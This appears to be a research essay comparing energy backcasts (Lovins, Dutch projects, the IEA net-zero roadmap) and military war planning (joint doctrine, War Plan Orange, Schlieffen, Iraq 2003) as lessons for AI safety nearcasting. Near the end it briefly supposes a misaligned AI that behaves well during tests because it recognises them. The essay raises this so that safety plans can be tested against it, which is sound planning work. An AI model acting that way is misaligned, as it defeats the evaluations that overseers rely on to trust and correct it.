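A backcast describes a path to a desired future without predicting that people will take it, so it isn't wrong just because that future did not arrive. It makes more sense to judge it by whether people could have followed the path, whether anyone acted on it, and whether its near-term advice was sound.

A town may ignore a feasible plan or follow a bad one. If the town reaches its goal without a step that the planners called necessary, they were wrong about that step. If it takes every step and still misses the goal, the steps were not enough. If it takes none of them, nobody learns much about the plan. Real cases are usually harder to judge because governments follow some parts of a plan and ignore others.

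### Forty years of the soft path

On Lovins's 1976 soft path, Americans would use about 95 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) of energy in 2000, up from about 75 a year at the time. Forty years later, in Trellis' *A trip down the soft energy path*, Lovins reports that his path was 4 per cent below actual energy use in 2000, which implies that actual use was about 99 quads. MasterResource, a blog critical of his ideas, also puts the error at 4 per cent.

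Most forecasters had expected far higher energy use. According to *Energy in Retrospect*, the usual forecast in the early 1970s was about 115 quads by 1985, more than the country used even in 2000. The magazine *Rain* printed a table in which Lovins tracked the forecasts for 2000 as they fell.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Quads in 2000 | Error against 99 quads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1972 | 160 | +62% |
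| Lovins | 1972 | 125 | +26% |
| Edison Electric Institute (power companies) | 1976 | 140 | +41% |
| Energy Research and Development Administration | 1976 | 124 | +25% |
| Lovins's soft path | 1976 | 95 | −4% |

Lovins writes that the best econometric forecasts of the time were 60 to 70 per cent too high. That fits the Atomic Energy Commission's figure from 1972, but by 1976 the forecast from the government's energy research agency was only about 25 per cent too high. The "high" projection from the Institute for Energy Analysis, the physicist Alvin Weinberg's research group, was 126 quads. Lovins's forecast was still much better than the official ones, though by less than he suggests, and his own 1972 forecast was as inaccurate as theirs were in 1976.

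Lovins also cites a review that found his article was the only one of dozens of mid-1970s studies to foresee 2000 accurately. He had a reason for his figure, although one of dozens of very different figures could have come close by luck. He asked what people wanted energy for, such as hot showers and cold beer, and how little energy could provide it, while other planners extended the past growth in demand.

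Lovins was much less successful on renewable energy, which was supposed to meet all of the country's needs by 2025. In 2015, with four-fifths of the time gone, renewables supplied 10 per cent of its energy and 14 per cent of its electricity. Lovins thinks they took off in about 2010, "roughly 35 years late". An earlier paper from RMI, the institute he co-founded, had put the delay at a decade.

Lovins mainly blames the government. His path assumed "aggressive support" for renewables, but by his count federal policy was largely hostile to them for 32 of the 40 years. RMI mentions cuts of more than 90 per cent in research budgets. This may well explain the delay, but Lovins counts the match on demand as foresight, even though he insists the path was never a forecast, while he blames others for the miss on supply. If a path needs decades of political support, its feasibility depends partly on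 whether that support was likely.

The record also weakens Lovins's claim that the hard and soft paths exclude each other. For decades Americans used about as much energy as the soft path projected, but got it from a mix of sources much closer to the hard path's. Lovins thinks events have confirmed his claim because the two kinds of technology still compete for market share and political influence, but technologies can compete without excluding each other.

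Even on energy demand, the country was falling behind the soft path by 2015. On that path, energy use per dollar of economic output would fall by 72 per cent in 50 years, but it actually fell by 56 per cent in the first 40. To catch up by 2025, it would have had to fall by another 36 per cent in ten years, after falling by only 24 per cent in the previous fifteen. This supports MasterResource's view that the path's figure of 75 quads for 2025 would be far too low.

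Lovins's advice to save energy has aged well, but he chose the wrong fuel as a temporary bridge to renewables. He recommended coal because experts at the time mistakenly believed that natural gas was scarce. Gas turned out to be abundant, and Lovins now says he would have recommended it instead.

### Three Dutch projects

Lovins was one author addressing a whole country, whereas the Dutch researchers of the 1990s brought together the organisations that would have to act. In *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, Quist (2007) followed up three of their projects five to ten years after they ended. He had worked on one of the projects and run another, so he was not a neutral judge, but the project he ran was the one that failed.

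The first project concerned protein foods that could replace meat. According to lecture slides from TU Delft (2007), its vision was for these foods to replace 40 per cent of meat by 2040. The second planned how farming could share land with nature, recreation and water management, using the Winterswijk region as a test. The third looked at how households could eat more sustainably.

| | Protein foods | Shared land use | Household food |
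|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About €2 million | About €2 million | About €200,000 |
| People taking part | 100–150 | 100–150 | 40–50 |
| Visions developed | One | One | Three |
| Backing from the top of ministries and partner organisations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Individuals who championed the vision | Two | Two | None |
| Most participants' influence on content | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | High |
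| Follow-up | Substantial | Substantial | Very little |

The protein project led to a research programme with €1.5 million of outside funding, and companies spent an estimated €5–10 million on developing products and supply chains. The dairy company Campina brought a meat alternative to market. In Winterswijk, a programme worth another €5–10 million involved 50 to 100 organisations and individuals, and the province and the local water board changed some of their practices. The household project produced a few funding proposals, and the small networks behind them broke up when funders rejected the proposals.

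Giving participants more say did not lead to more follow-up. Participants had the most influence on the content in the project that failed. In the other two projects, small groups of selected people shaped the vision at important moments, while many others contributed money, staff or research. Quist points out that people also have democratic reasons for wanting a say, whatever the effect on follow-up, and he does not conclude that organisers should keep the public out.

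Three cases are too few to show which condition mattered most. The household project differed from the others in almost every respect, and its budget, one-tenth the size, might alone explain its failure. Its organisers were also more interested in developing the method than in getting anyone to use the results. Quist does not rank the conditions, but he stresses government money and thinks most of the later activity would not have happened without it.

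*Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, a larger review from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, describes a 2011 workshop on 15 backcasts. Participants found that public participation and quantification were essential in every case. But no case lacked them, so we can't tell how much difference they made.

After ten years, even the two successful projects had produced only niches, or small areas of activity in research, business, government and public interest groups. Neither had transformed Dutch diets or farming. The agriculture ministry had stopped supporting the protein work, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important. Quist says the niches could be stepping stones to larger change over the next 30 to 40 years, but do not guarantee it.

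### Redrawing the path to net zero

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, produced a recent global backcast. In 2021 the presidency of the COP26 climate talks asked it what limiting global warming to 1.5°C would require of the energy sector. The IEA worked back from that limit to a path on which the sector's net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero by 2050.

The IEA's plan set more than 400 milestones. Its announcement, *Pathway to critical and formidable goal of net zero emissions by 2050*, lists some of the main ones. WBCSD's summary for businesses, *International Energy Agency ‘Net Zero by 2050 report’*, adds others, including a ban on new oil and gas boilers in 2025. By 2023, several of the milestones could be compared with events.

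| Milestone or assumption in 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| No investment in new fossil fuel supply projects from 2021 | Companies approved more projects |
| Demand for fossil fuels starts to fall | Demand rose, and energy emissions reached a record 37 billion tonnes in 2022 |
| The world adds 630 gigawatts of solar power a year by 2030 | Ahead of the path in 2023 |
| The world adds 390 gigawatts of wind power a year by 2030 | Growing too slowly in 2023 |
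| Electric cars make up 60 per cent of sales by 2030 | On course in 2023 for about two-thirds |
| Carbon capture grows quickly | Continued to underperform |

The IEA's *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023) reported the rise in fossil fuel demand and the progress of solar power, and revised the path to net zero. According to *The updated IEA Net Zero Emissions (NZE) roadmap shows solar and EVs*, by the shareholder group ACCR, the new path relied more on solar power, electric cars and batteries, and less on wind and carbon capture. New fossil fuel projects meant higher emissions in 2030, so emissions had to fall faster between 2030 and 2050.

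The agency used the backcast sensibly, changing the route as it learned which technologies were growing quickly. The backcast was also a better guide to some technologies than projections based on existing policy. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* notes that fast-improving clean technologies greatly outpaced such projections, though overall progress was still too slow for net zero.

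In its 2025 revision, the IEA kept the 2050 date but accepted slower emissions cuts in the near term. According to its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025), warming on the new path would peak at more than 1.6°C and stay above 1.5°C for several decades. In the 2026 version, described in the IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)*, warming is just below 1.7°C in 2050. It returns to 1.5°C by 2100 only if technologies not yet proven at large scale remove carbon dioxide from the air.

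In 2023 the IEA warned about having to rely on carbon removal. It modelled a "Delayed Action Case", in which governments did too little before 2030 and later had to remove nearly 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air every year, using technologies it called expensive and unproven. In 2025 its main path to 1.5°C also depended on unproven carbon removal.

The IEA thus faced the same choice as the town that missed its 2035 milestone. It kept the date for reaching zero and let total emissions rise. As the IEA openly explains, "1.5°C" now means a temperature the world would return to after decades above it.

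Resources for the Future, an American research institute, concluded in 2026 that limiting warming to 1.5°C was no longer plausible, according to a summary in REGlobal's *Global Energy Outlook 2026 report*. The IEA claims only that a path to the goal exists, so the two institutions disagree less than it seems. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article on the agency's latest outlook, that the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C. In the IEA's 2026 path, electricity supplies 35 per cent of energy use by 2035, a target that governments failed to adopt at the COP31 talks in November.

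If planners can always redraw the path, no missed milestone will show that the goal is out of reach. They could avoid this by deciding in advance what would count as failure, such as a peak temperature above a certain level or a need for more carbon removal than anyone has shown to be possible.

### Who gets the credit?

When part of a backcast comes true, its supporters may have caused it, or it might have happened without them. Companies that joined the Dutch protein project were probably already interested in meat alternatives. Quist found that the market for vegetarian food was growing, that foreign food companies were investing in it, and that some of the Dutch companies developing products had not taken part in the main follow-up research programme. His study did not compare participating companies with similar ones that had never heard of the project.

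Some of the progress that these backcasts called for had causes that predate them. Congress passed fuel-economy standards for cars in 1975, a year before Lovins published his article. By his own account, the standards helped to cut the oil used per dollar of output by an average of 5.2 per cent a year. High oil prices also encouraged people to use less oil. The IEA says that the cost of solar power, wind power, heat pumps and batteries fell by close to 80 per cent between 2010 and 2022, and most of those years came before its 2021 plan. Governments also spent heavily on clean energy in response to the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Solar power would probably have grown quickly without the plan.

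The IEA has a better claim to have influenced the promise governments made at the COP28 talks in 2023 to triple renewable energy capacity and double the rate of efficiency improvement by 2030. The agency says its 2021 plan and 2023 update played a "key role". It is hardly impartial, but the claim is plausible because the update, published shortly before the talks, called for the same targets. It is harder to tell how much extra capacity anyone will build because of the promise.

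Researchers could offer several similar towns the same money and expert help, ask a randomly chosen half to plan backwards, and compare what the towns have done after five years. Without such a comparison, researchers may credit the method with results that came from the money.

### What a backcast could change in a few years

Backcasters influenced some decisions quickly. President Carter invited Lovins to the White House about a year after the article appeared and, by Lovins's account, found it very helpful in forming his energy policy. The COP28 promise came less than three years after the IEA's plan. These early results were mostly attention, research money and commitments. Change took much longer when it required millions of people to replace equipment, or an industry to give up a profitable business. Lovins complains that weak standards wasted two complete replacements of America's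 car fleet.

If transformative AI is about three years away, a backcast could still affect what research gets funded and what governments promise. It seems much less likely to produce a working system of international inspections in that time. Even the planning may take too long. The two larger Dutch projects took place between 1993 and 1997, and a consultation that started now and followed a similar schedule could end after the delay in *AI 2040* is supposed to begin.

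A few companies make many of the most important decisions about AI, which gives AI planners one advantage over energy planners. A company can change how it tests or protects its models without waiting for anyone to replace a car or a boiler. A backcast written for those companies might therefore have an effect within months, if their leaders want to follow it. An agreement between rival governments is more like the energy cases, because it needs the cooperation of people who expect to lose from it. The Dutch agriculture ministry withdrew its support when much less was at stake.

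Quist's results suggest that planners in a hurry should concentrate on a single vision and recruit a few people with money and authority early. The evidence for this is thin, and the people left out may reject a plan that imposes risks on them.

AI planners also need to watch for assumptions like unproven carbon removal. Suppose the American and Chinese governments miss the date by which they had to start talks. The planners could keep their goal on paper by assuming that future AI systems will solve the remaining safety problems in the time left. The assumption might prove true, but the planners would have replaced a missed step with a technology that does not exist yet. They should say so openly when they revise the plan, and work out what would happen if the technology failed.

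## How do armed forces plan for war with a named adversary?

Officers planning for a war that could start next month have to use the troops, ships and aircraft their country already has, against an opponent who will try to wreck the plan. They can't count on unproven technology the way the IEA counted on carbon removal.

The main American planning manual is Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*. Officers on the Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning* (2026) course study the July 2025 edition, but outsiders have to rely on the 2020 edition because the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) limit online access to current manuals to people with a military access card. Commanders may depart from the manual, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* describes joint doctrine as "official advice" that comes second to the commander's judgement.

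### Who orders a plan, and how detailed it is

American law requires the Secretary of Defense, with the President's approval, to issue written guidance on contingency plans at least every two years. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs turns this guidance into tasks for the combatant commanders, the senior officers responsible for regions such as the Indo-Pacific or functions such as transport. Their staffs write the plans and send them to Washington for review under the rules in the Department of Defense's *Plan Review and Approval Process* (2020). Civilian leaders take part because a war plan can contain political choices, such as whether to strike an enemy's territory early or rely on an ally's bases.

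The manual sets out four levels of detail.

| Level | Product | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's estimate | Possible courses of action and a recommendation |
| 2 | Base plan | How the operation would unfold, the main forces and a rough timetable |
| 3 | Concept plan | A shortened operation plan that the staff would have to expand before using it, sometimes with a deployment schedule |
| 4 | Operation plan | The full plan, with annexes on subjects such as intelligence and supply, and a detailed deployment schedule |

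The deployment schedule lists which units go, in what order, by what transport and when they must arrive. Suppose the United States plans to send two brigades to an ally with one large airfield. Each brigade needs 60 flights, and the airfield can handle 12 a day. The first brigade would finish arriving on day 5 and the second on day 10. If the commander had promised the ally both brigades within a week, the schedule would show that this was impossible.

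Planners also prepare for events to go differently than expected. A branch is an option built into the plan in case conditions change, for example if a neighbouring country closes its airspace. A sequel is a later operation that depends on how the current one ends, whether in victory, defeat or stalemate.

*Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, from The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher of military handbooks, lists seven steps for writing a plan. The staff begins when it receives guidance, then analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, plays each one out in a war game and compares them. The commander then approves one, and the staff writes the plan or order. When officers review an existing plan, they decide whether to refine, adapt, terminate or execute it.

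Planners can follow the same steps in a crisis, but they may have only days or hours. They know at least roughly what has happened and can find out which units are available. They look for an existing plan to adapt. Eisenhower expected them to throw the old plan away, but they would still know what they learned while making it, such as how many flights an airfield can take.

### The rules for assumptions

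Planners lack many of the facts they need. They may not know whether the ally will open its airfield, for example, so they assume it will and carry on. Under the manual, an assumption must be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. The last condition limits the number of assumptions. If the plan would be the same whether or not a neighbour stayed neutral, planners have no reason to assume anything about the neighbour. They also must not assume away the enemy's strengths or credit their own side with capabilities it is unlikely to have.

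Assumptions also pass down the chain of command. Under the 2006 edition of the manual, junior commanders had to treat their superiors' assumptions as true unless they had proof otherwise, but they were supposed to challenge any that looked unrealistic. Some assumptions can stay in a plan for years because nobody can check them until a crisis begins. The staff must then replace them with facts as soon as possible.

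Marshall (2011), in *The Joker Is Wild*, accepted the definition but thought the manual gave officers too little help in applying it. He was a retired brigadier general who had been deputy director of plans and policy at US European Command. He complained that doctrine required assumptions to be valid but provided no method for checking them or judging how much depended on them. The 2006 edition also told staffs to try to resolve all assumptions before issuing the order to begin. Marshall worried that officers would conclude they could stop managing assumptions once the operation started, although commanders often have to make their most important decisions with incomplete information.

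He was especially concerned about unstated assumptions. In his example, planners ordered to evacuate all American citizens from a country in crisis might choose collection points and a safe destination without noticing that they were assuming the citizens could reach those points. They might also count on hiring civilian aircraft, which could be unavailable if fighting broke out.

Marshall wanted staffs to ask what difference each assumption makes, how sensitive it is to small changes, and what happens if it is wrong. They would record the answers in a table, next to the decision that depends on the assumption, the information needed to check it, and any branch plan. He gave "uncertain" its own colour in the ratings, which is sensible because an unassessed risk is different from a moderate one.

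The second brigade's arrival date is sensitive to the airfield's capacity. If the airfield can handle 11 flights a day instead of 12, the brigade is complete on day 11, but if it can handle only 6, the brigade is not complete until day 20. An ally that can hold out for 12 days would survive the first error but not the second. The staff therefore needs to know whether anything could halve the airfield's capacity, and should write a branch plan in case something does.

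Marshall offered no evidence that staffs who used his table planned better. The table is also of limited use for planning years ahead, because its time categories run from "immediate" to "48+ hours" and suit an operation already under way. Officers can only rate assumptions they have noticed, so Marshall proposed that a red team, a group trained to challenge a plan, look for the rest. Researchers at RAND had already developed a method, assumption-based planning, to address this problem.

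### Planning with the forces that exist

The syllabus divides the military's work into force employment, force development and force design. In the Joint Staff's system, employment covers roughly the next three years, development about two to seven years ahead, and design about five to fifteen. Contingency planning is part of employment, so a plan for a war next year can't include a submarine that the navy will receive in 2035.

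Even existing forces may not be available in a crisis. Planners work with units that the commander can reasonably expect to receive, but the Pentagon may need them elsewhere. Two plans that each look feasible may be impossible to carry out at the same time because they depend on the same transport aircraft.

This is the closest parallel to nearcasting. Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan, which doesn't rely on a breakthrough in safety research, follows almost the same rule. Long-term safety research is more like force design, because it may produce better tools that planners can't yet count on.

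Military planners connect the two kinds of work by reporting the shortages they find. A staff that discovers the airfield bottleneck can ask for runway repair equipment, but must plan without it until it arrives. A nearcaster could likewise write a plan that uses only the safety tests that exist today, and keep a separate list of the new tests that would improve it most. The plan would still be usable if research failed to produce those tests.

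The parallel is weaker for the threat. An intelligence officer can count an adversary's missiles, though perhaps not accurately, but nobody can inspect a transformative AI that does not exist yet. The nearcaster has to plan for this threat while assuming that little else has changed. It is also unclear whether to count the new AI among the available forces. Magma's leaders might use it to speed up safety research, but only if they could trust it.

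### One opponent or many?

In threat-based planning, military planners design future forces around a named opponent. They estimate what it could bring to a war and work out what would defeat it. During the 1990s, American planners largely based the size of their forces on two regional wars, with Iraq and North Korea as the standard opponents.

In 2001 the Department of Defense announced that it would move to capabilities-based planning. Planners using this approach ask what their forces should be able to do across a wide range of possible wars, including ones against opponents they have not thought of. Paul Davis, a RAND researcher who did much to develop it, describes it in *Capabilities-based planning* as a general approach to strategic planning, though one associated mainly with the department.

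Capabilities-based planning could become an excuse to buy everything, since almost any weapon would be useful in some imaginable war. Davis (2007), in *Rethinking Defense Planning*, therefore insists that planners work within a budget that forces them to choose. He wants forces to be flexible, adaptive and robust, by which he means able to take on different missions, cope with different circumstances and withstand setbacks. The tools Davis (2002) proposes in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* include portfolio methods, which planners use to compare whole sets of investments instead of judging each weapon by itself.

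Suppose the planners in the airfield example can afford either air defences designed to stop the named adversary's missiles or transport aircraft that can land on short, rough runways. The air defences are the better purchase if the war happens as expected. The aircraft would help less in that war, but they would still be useful if the adversary bought different missiles or the war began somewhere else. The choice depends on how confident the planners are about the adversary and how bad it would be to lose the war they expect.

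Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* argues that basing plans on threats alone made flexible planning nearly impossible and left planners too "blinkered" to see other dangers. It lists five surprises: the Gulf War, Kosovo, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the insurgency in Iraq and the revival of the Taliban. It also cites Davis's view that capabilities-based planning encourages "prudent worrying".

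The list is weaker evidence than it looks. The Iraqi insurgency and the Taliban's revival both came after the department had announced the new approach, though the army that faced them had bought most of its equipment and trained most of its officers under the old approach. Planners who prepare for a broad range of wars can also fail to prepare for the one that occurs.

Supporters of threat-based planning argue that a real opponent gives planners something definite to measure their forces against. They can compare their stock of missiles with the number of ships they would have to sink, and a legislature can see what it is paying for. A specific threat also makes it harder to ignore distance and geography. The 2018 National Defense Strategy again put named rivals, China and Russia, at the centre of American planning.

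The magazine recommends mixing the two approaches, and planners find it hard to avoid doing so in practice. In a US Army War College workbook on capabilities-based planning, described by War Room (2025), planners start with the current situation and test their ideas in specific scenarios. Those scenarios need opponents, but planners no longer design the whole force around one of them.

### Playing the enemy

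A deployment schedule can show that the brigades would arrive on time if nobody interfered. Planners hold a war game to find out how an opponent might respond. In a staff war game, one group plays its own side and another plays the enemy. The first group makes a move, the second responds, and the first answers. A referee or a set of rules decides the result of each exchange. Under American doctrine, staffs test a course of action against both the enemy's most likely response and its most dangerous one.

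In the example, the enemy player might attack the runway at the end of day 2 and halve its capacity. By then 24 of the 120 flights have landed. The remaining 96 take another 16 days at 6 a day, so the second brigade is complete on day 18 instead of day 10. The American player responds by sending half the remaining flights to an airfield in a neighbouring country, which can also handle 6 a day. All the troops then land by day 10, but those diverted have to cross the border by road, and the neighbouring country has to agree.

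The war game has revealed an assumption about the neighbour that was not in the original plan. The staff can now write a branch plan for the second airfield, find out whether the neighbour is likely to cooperate, and work out the latest day the commander could switch. They do this before comparing the courses of action, because one that looks efficient may depend on the enemy doing nothing.

Students at the Air Command and Staff College practise this with an invented crisis in the South China Sea. Later in the course, they test their plan for an air operation in two days of simulated fighting, then report to their instructor, who plays the commander, on what happened and what they would change.

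War games are less useful if the organisers restrict the enemy too much. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played the enemy commander. He sent messages by motorcycle instead of radio, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the fleet and later restricted what he could do. They had some reason to continue, since thousands of real troops were waiting to train. But once Van Riper was restricted, the exercise could no longer test whether the American plan would survive an opponent like him.

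A single war game can show that a plan has a particular weakness, but not how likely the plan is to work, because different players might have made different moves. The people playing the enemy may also think too much like the officers they are playing against, so planners need players who know the adversary well and are allowed to embarrass the commander.

### A nearcast by military standards

Karnofsky's Magma story most resembles a commander's estimate, in which a staff lays out the options and recommends one, so it would be unfair to expect the detail of a full operation plan. A commander who receives an estimate can act on it or order more work, but nobody at a real AI company has to respond to a nearcast. A nearcaster could at least address each recommendation to a specific official or executive who could carry it out, and ask them what would prevent it.

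The next gap is in resources. If a nearcaster recommends three months of safety testing, someone has to say how many researchers and how much computing power it would take, and which other project would lose them. If the tests need 40 specialists and the company employs 25, its leaders can hire more people, test less or delay for longer, but they should discover the shortage before the three months begin. Two plans may also count on the same specialists, just as two war plans may count on the same brigades.

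Nearcasters also need someone to play the other side. A player acting as Magma's rival might speed up, offer to slow down along with Magma, or ask its government for help. A second player could act as a misaligned AI that behaves well during tests because it recognises them. That player would have to guess at abilities no AI has yet shown, so the results would be less reliable than those of a game about known missiles. They could still show that a plan works only if the AI doesn't try to evade it.

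Marshall noticed that military decision charts often imply the commander will wait for nearly complete information, and that few record the risk of waiting. Magma's leaders face the same risk. Another month of testing may reveal a fault in their system, but it also shortens their lead. A usable plan would specify how much of that lead they are willing to lose and what evidence would make them stop testing earlier or continue longer.

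Finally, a nearcast needs a person responsible for it and a date for revision. Since AI's abilities change so quickly, the planners could review it every six months, and immediately if a rival halves Magma's lead or a safety test the plan relies on stops working.

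## What do past war plans show about planning against a known rival?

The United States began planning for a war with Japan in about 1906. When the war came in 1941, the United States won with a strategy close to the one its navy had worked out beforehand. Germany went to war in 1914 with only one up-to-date plan, which failed within six weeks. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in three weeks but were unprepared for the occupation. In all three cases, professional staffs had studied a named opponent for years.

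### War Plan Orange

American planners gave each possible enemy a colour: red for Britain, black for Germany, green for Mexico and orange for Japan. Some of the early plans were little more than abstract exercises, according to Louis Morton's *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. The army and navy revised the Orange plan often, because they considered Japan the most likely enemy.

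The American planners' main difficulty was distance. The Philippines, which the United States had taken from Spain in 1898, are about 7,000 miles from the American west coast. A Japanese force could reach Manila in three days, while an American one would need several weeks. The planners therefore assumed that Japan would attack the Philippines first and that the garrison would hold Manila Bay until the fleet arrived. The fleet would then defeat Japan's navy and cut off its trade. The planners also assumed that neither country would have allies.

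Edward Miller spent 20 years in the archives for his history of the plan and found two schools of thought among the planners, whom he called "thrusters" and "cautionaries" (The Tides of History, *Book Review*, 2020). The thrusters wanted the fleet to sail for the Philippines almost at once, to save the garrison and its harbour. The cautionaries wanted to capture islands along the way and build bases on them, which would probably mean losing the Philippines but would bring the fleet to Japan's waters fit to fight.

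The quick thrust became harder after the First World War. Japan took over Germany's islands in the central Pacific, and in a 1922 treaty the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases west of Hawaii. Navy planners concluded that year that Japan could take the Philippines before the fleet got there. Leonard Wood, the American governor-general of the islands, thought abandoning them would be dishonourable and wanted the planners to keep working until they found a way to save them. The 1924 plan, which Morton calls "a statement of hopes", called for 50,000 men, more than a third of the army, to sail from the west coast when war broke out.

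| Version | How the fleet would cross the Pacific | What the Philippine garrison had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Sail to the Philippines, securing its supply line on the way | Hold out for three or four months |
| 1924 | Send reinforcements directly | Hold Manila Bay as a base for the fleet |
| 1928 | Take more time to assemble and to protect its supply line | Hold the entrance to the bay, and the rest if possible |
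| 1935 | Advance in stages, building bases in the Marshall and Caroline Islands | Hold Manila Bay until the fleet fought its way through |
| 1936 | As in 1935 | Hold only the entrance, with no planned reinforcements from the army |
| 1938 | Advance in stages, with no timetable | Hold Manila Bay, with no mention of reinforcements |

In 1933 Stanley Embick, the general commanding the fortress at the mouth of Manila Bay, wrote that sending the fleet early would be "literally an act of madness". He thought his fortress could hold out for about a year, but that the fleet would need two or three years to fight its way across the Pacific.

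In the same year, officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, simulated the war in their annual "Big Game". The naval analyst Norman Friedman says in an essay for the Hoover Institution that an evaluator's comments on the result led the head of the navy to revise the plan. The game had exposed a problem with repairs. Torpedoes would damage American ships on the way, and the nearest base able to repair battleships was Pearl Harbor, 5,000 miles behind them. If the Americans set out with 15 battleships against Japan's 9, the ratio that the 1922 treaty allowed, Japan would have the larger fleet once 7 American battleships had gone back for repairs.

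Friedman may give this game too much credit. Rear Admiral Raymond Rodgers had proposed an advance through the islands in 1911, and the planners had decided in 1926 that the United States would need to control the Marshalls, Carolines and Marianas first. The game probably helped settle an old argument within the navy.

The army and navy kept arguing about how far west to fight, and in 1938 Embick and Admiral James Richardson wrote a compromise. It gave no date for the fleet's arrival, because the planners no longer believed the garrison could hold out. But they did not admit this openly in any version of the plan. Congress would not pay to defend the Philippines, but the government would not give them up, so the planners kept a mission they did not expect the soldiers to survive. Japan captured the garrison in the spring of 1942.

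Other parts of the plan proved largely accurate. Every version since the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had assumed that Japan would begin with a surprise attack, and the 1936 version mentioned the danger of a raid on Hawaii. From November 1943, American forces advanced through the Gilbert, Marshall and Mariana Islands while submarines cut off Japan's shipping. Miller judged the plan a success because the war followed its broad course.

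But the United States fought Japan alongside allies and gave priority to defeating Germany. Aircraft carriers and submarines filled much of the role that the planners had expected battleships to fill, and the two battle fleets never met in one decisive battle.

The planners also misjudged why Japan would fight. In 1933 the army's staff thought Japan depended too heavily on American trade to risk a war unless the United States intervened against it by force. This view was reasonable while the trade continued. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, the same dependence gave Japan's leaders a reason to attack before their oil ran out.

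### Germany before 1914

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its planners thought that Russia would need about six weeks to bring its full strength to the front, so they planned for most of the German army to defeat France within that time and then go east by train. The army would march through neutral Belgium to get around the French border fortresses.

The German army's railway staff had worked out the timing in detail. In August 1914 about 2,150 trains crossed a single bridge at Cologne in a little over two weeks, roughly one every ten minutes. German troops also had to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days, because its forts blocked the route of two armies. A government can usually keep negotiating after it calls up its army, but the German plan required invading neutral Belgium almost immediately.

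The general staff also had a plan to send most of the army against Russia, but stopped updating it in 1913. On 1 August 1914 the German ambassador in London reported, mistakenly, that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. Kaiser Wilhelm II told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Within hours the offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, so his refusal probably did not change the course of the war. But if the offer had been real, Germany would have had no current plan for sending the army east.

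Moltke may have exaggerated. Hermann von Staab, a general who had worked on military railways, later argued that trains could have taken four of the seven western armies east by mid-August. But Staab was defending his own branch's reputation, and moving the men would not have given them supplies or a campaign plan when they arrived. Moltke also had his own reasons to refuse, since he had argued in 1912 that war was inevitable and the sooner it came the better. A timetable can limit leaders' options, but it can also help an adviser win an argument, because few politicians can check it.

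Historians disagree about where the plan came from. In the usual account, Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, set out a great sweep west of Paris in a 1905 memorandum, and Moltke then weakened it. Terence Zuber, a retired American army officer with a doctorate in history, argues that the memorandum was a plea for a larger army and that Schlieffen preferred to let his enemies attack and then strike back. His *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* traces the usual account to German generals who, after the war, blamed Moltke for their defeat at the Battle of the Marne. StrategyPage's review of a later book by Zuber finds persuasive the claim that Germany had no single master plan for a quick victory over both enemies.

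Terence Holmes, Robert Foley, Gerhard Groß and Annika Mombauer all reject Zuber's thesis. According to Connecticut in World War I's *The Schlieffen Plan, part 3*, Holmes argues that Zuber focuses too much on Paris and presents Schlieffen's thinking as more rigid than it was. Holmes also says that Germany could have raised the extra troops and that Schlieffen did not see Russia as a threat in 1905, when it was losing a war with Japan.

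Holmes's point about Russia would help explain the events of 1914. Schlieffen could plan to send almost the whole army against France because Russia was weak. By 1914 Russia had rebuilt its forces and improved its railways, so Moltke was using a similar idea against a stronger pair of enemies. Zuber is right to distrust what the generals said after they lost, just as historians distrust some of Wack's account of his own success. But whoever is right about 1905, Moltke had only one current deployment to offer the Kaiser in 1914.

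Several German assumptions failed within weeks. Belgium resisted, and the invasion brought Britain into the war. Two Russian armies entered East Prussia in mid-August, before Russia had finished mobilising, and Moltke sent two corps (formations of tens of thousands of men) from the west to meet them. In September the French and British stopped the exhausted German armies at the Marne.

### Iraq in 2003

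The planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq wrote down some of their assumptions. *Top Secret Polo Step* (Battle and Blanton, 2007) published slides that US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, had prepared for President Bush and other leaders in 2002. The planners assumed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, that Iraqi soldiers would stay in their barracks, and that a "credible provisional government" would be ready by the day of the invasion, with the State Department's help.

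Gulf News' *US planned 2006 Iraq exit* reports that one slide showed American ground forces in Iraq falling from 270,000 to 5,000 within 45 months of the invasion, or by December 2006. There were actually about 140,000 that month, according to Salon (2007), which is about 28 times the estimate. In January 2007 the president asked for another 21,500 troops.

The slide came from an August 2002 draft, and its title called the figures "notional", so it was not a firm forecast. Elsewhere the planners gave the length of the period after combat as both "unknown" and "months". Thomas Blanton, who directs the archive that obtained the slides, calls it a delusion to think the period would last mere months. That is a little harsh, since 45 months is nearly four years. The more serious mistake was to plan a steady withdrawal without preparing for the possibility that the new government and the cooperative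 Iraqi army would not appear.

The planners of the Iraq invasion had warnings. The existing plan, last updated in 1998, called for more than 380,000 troops. General Anthony Zinni, who was responsible for the plan, saw gaps in its postwar planning, and in 1999 he held a war game called Desert Crossing to examine them. The players assumed a force of 400,000, and in the game Iraq still fell into disorder. Zinni later said that when he reminded Central Command of the game before the invasion, officers there had never heard of it.

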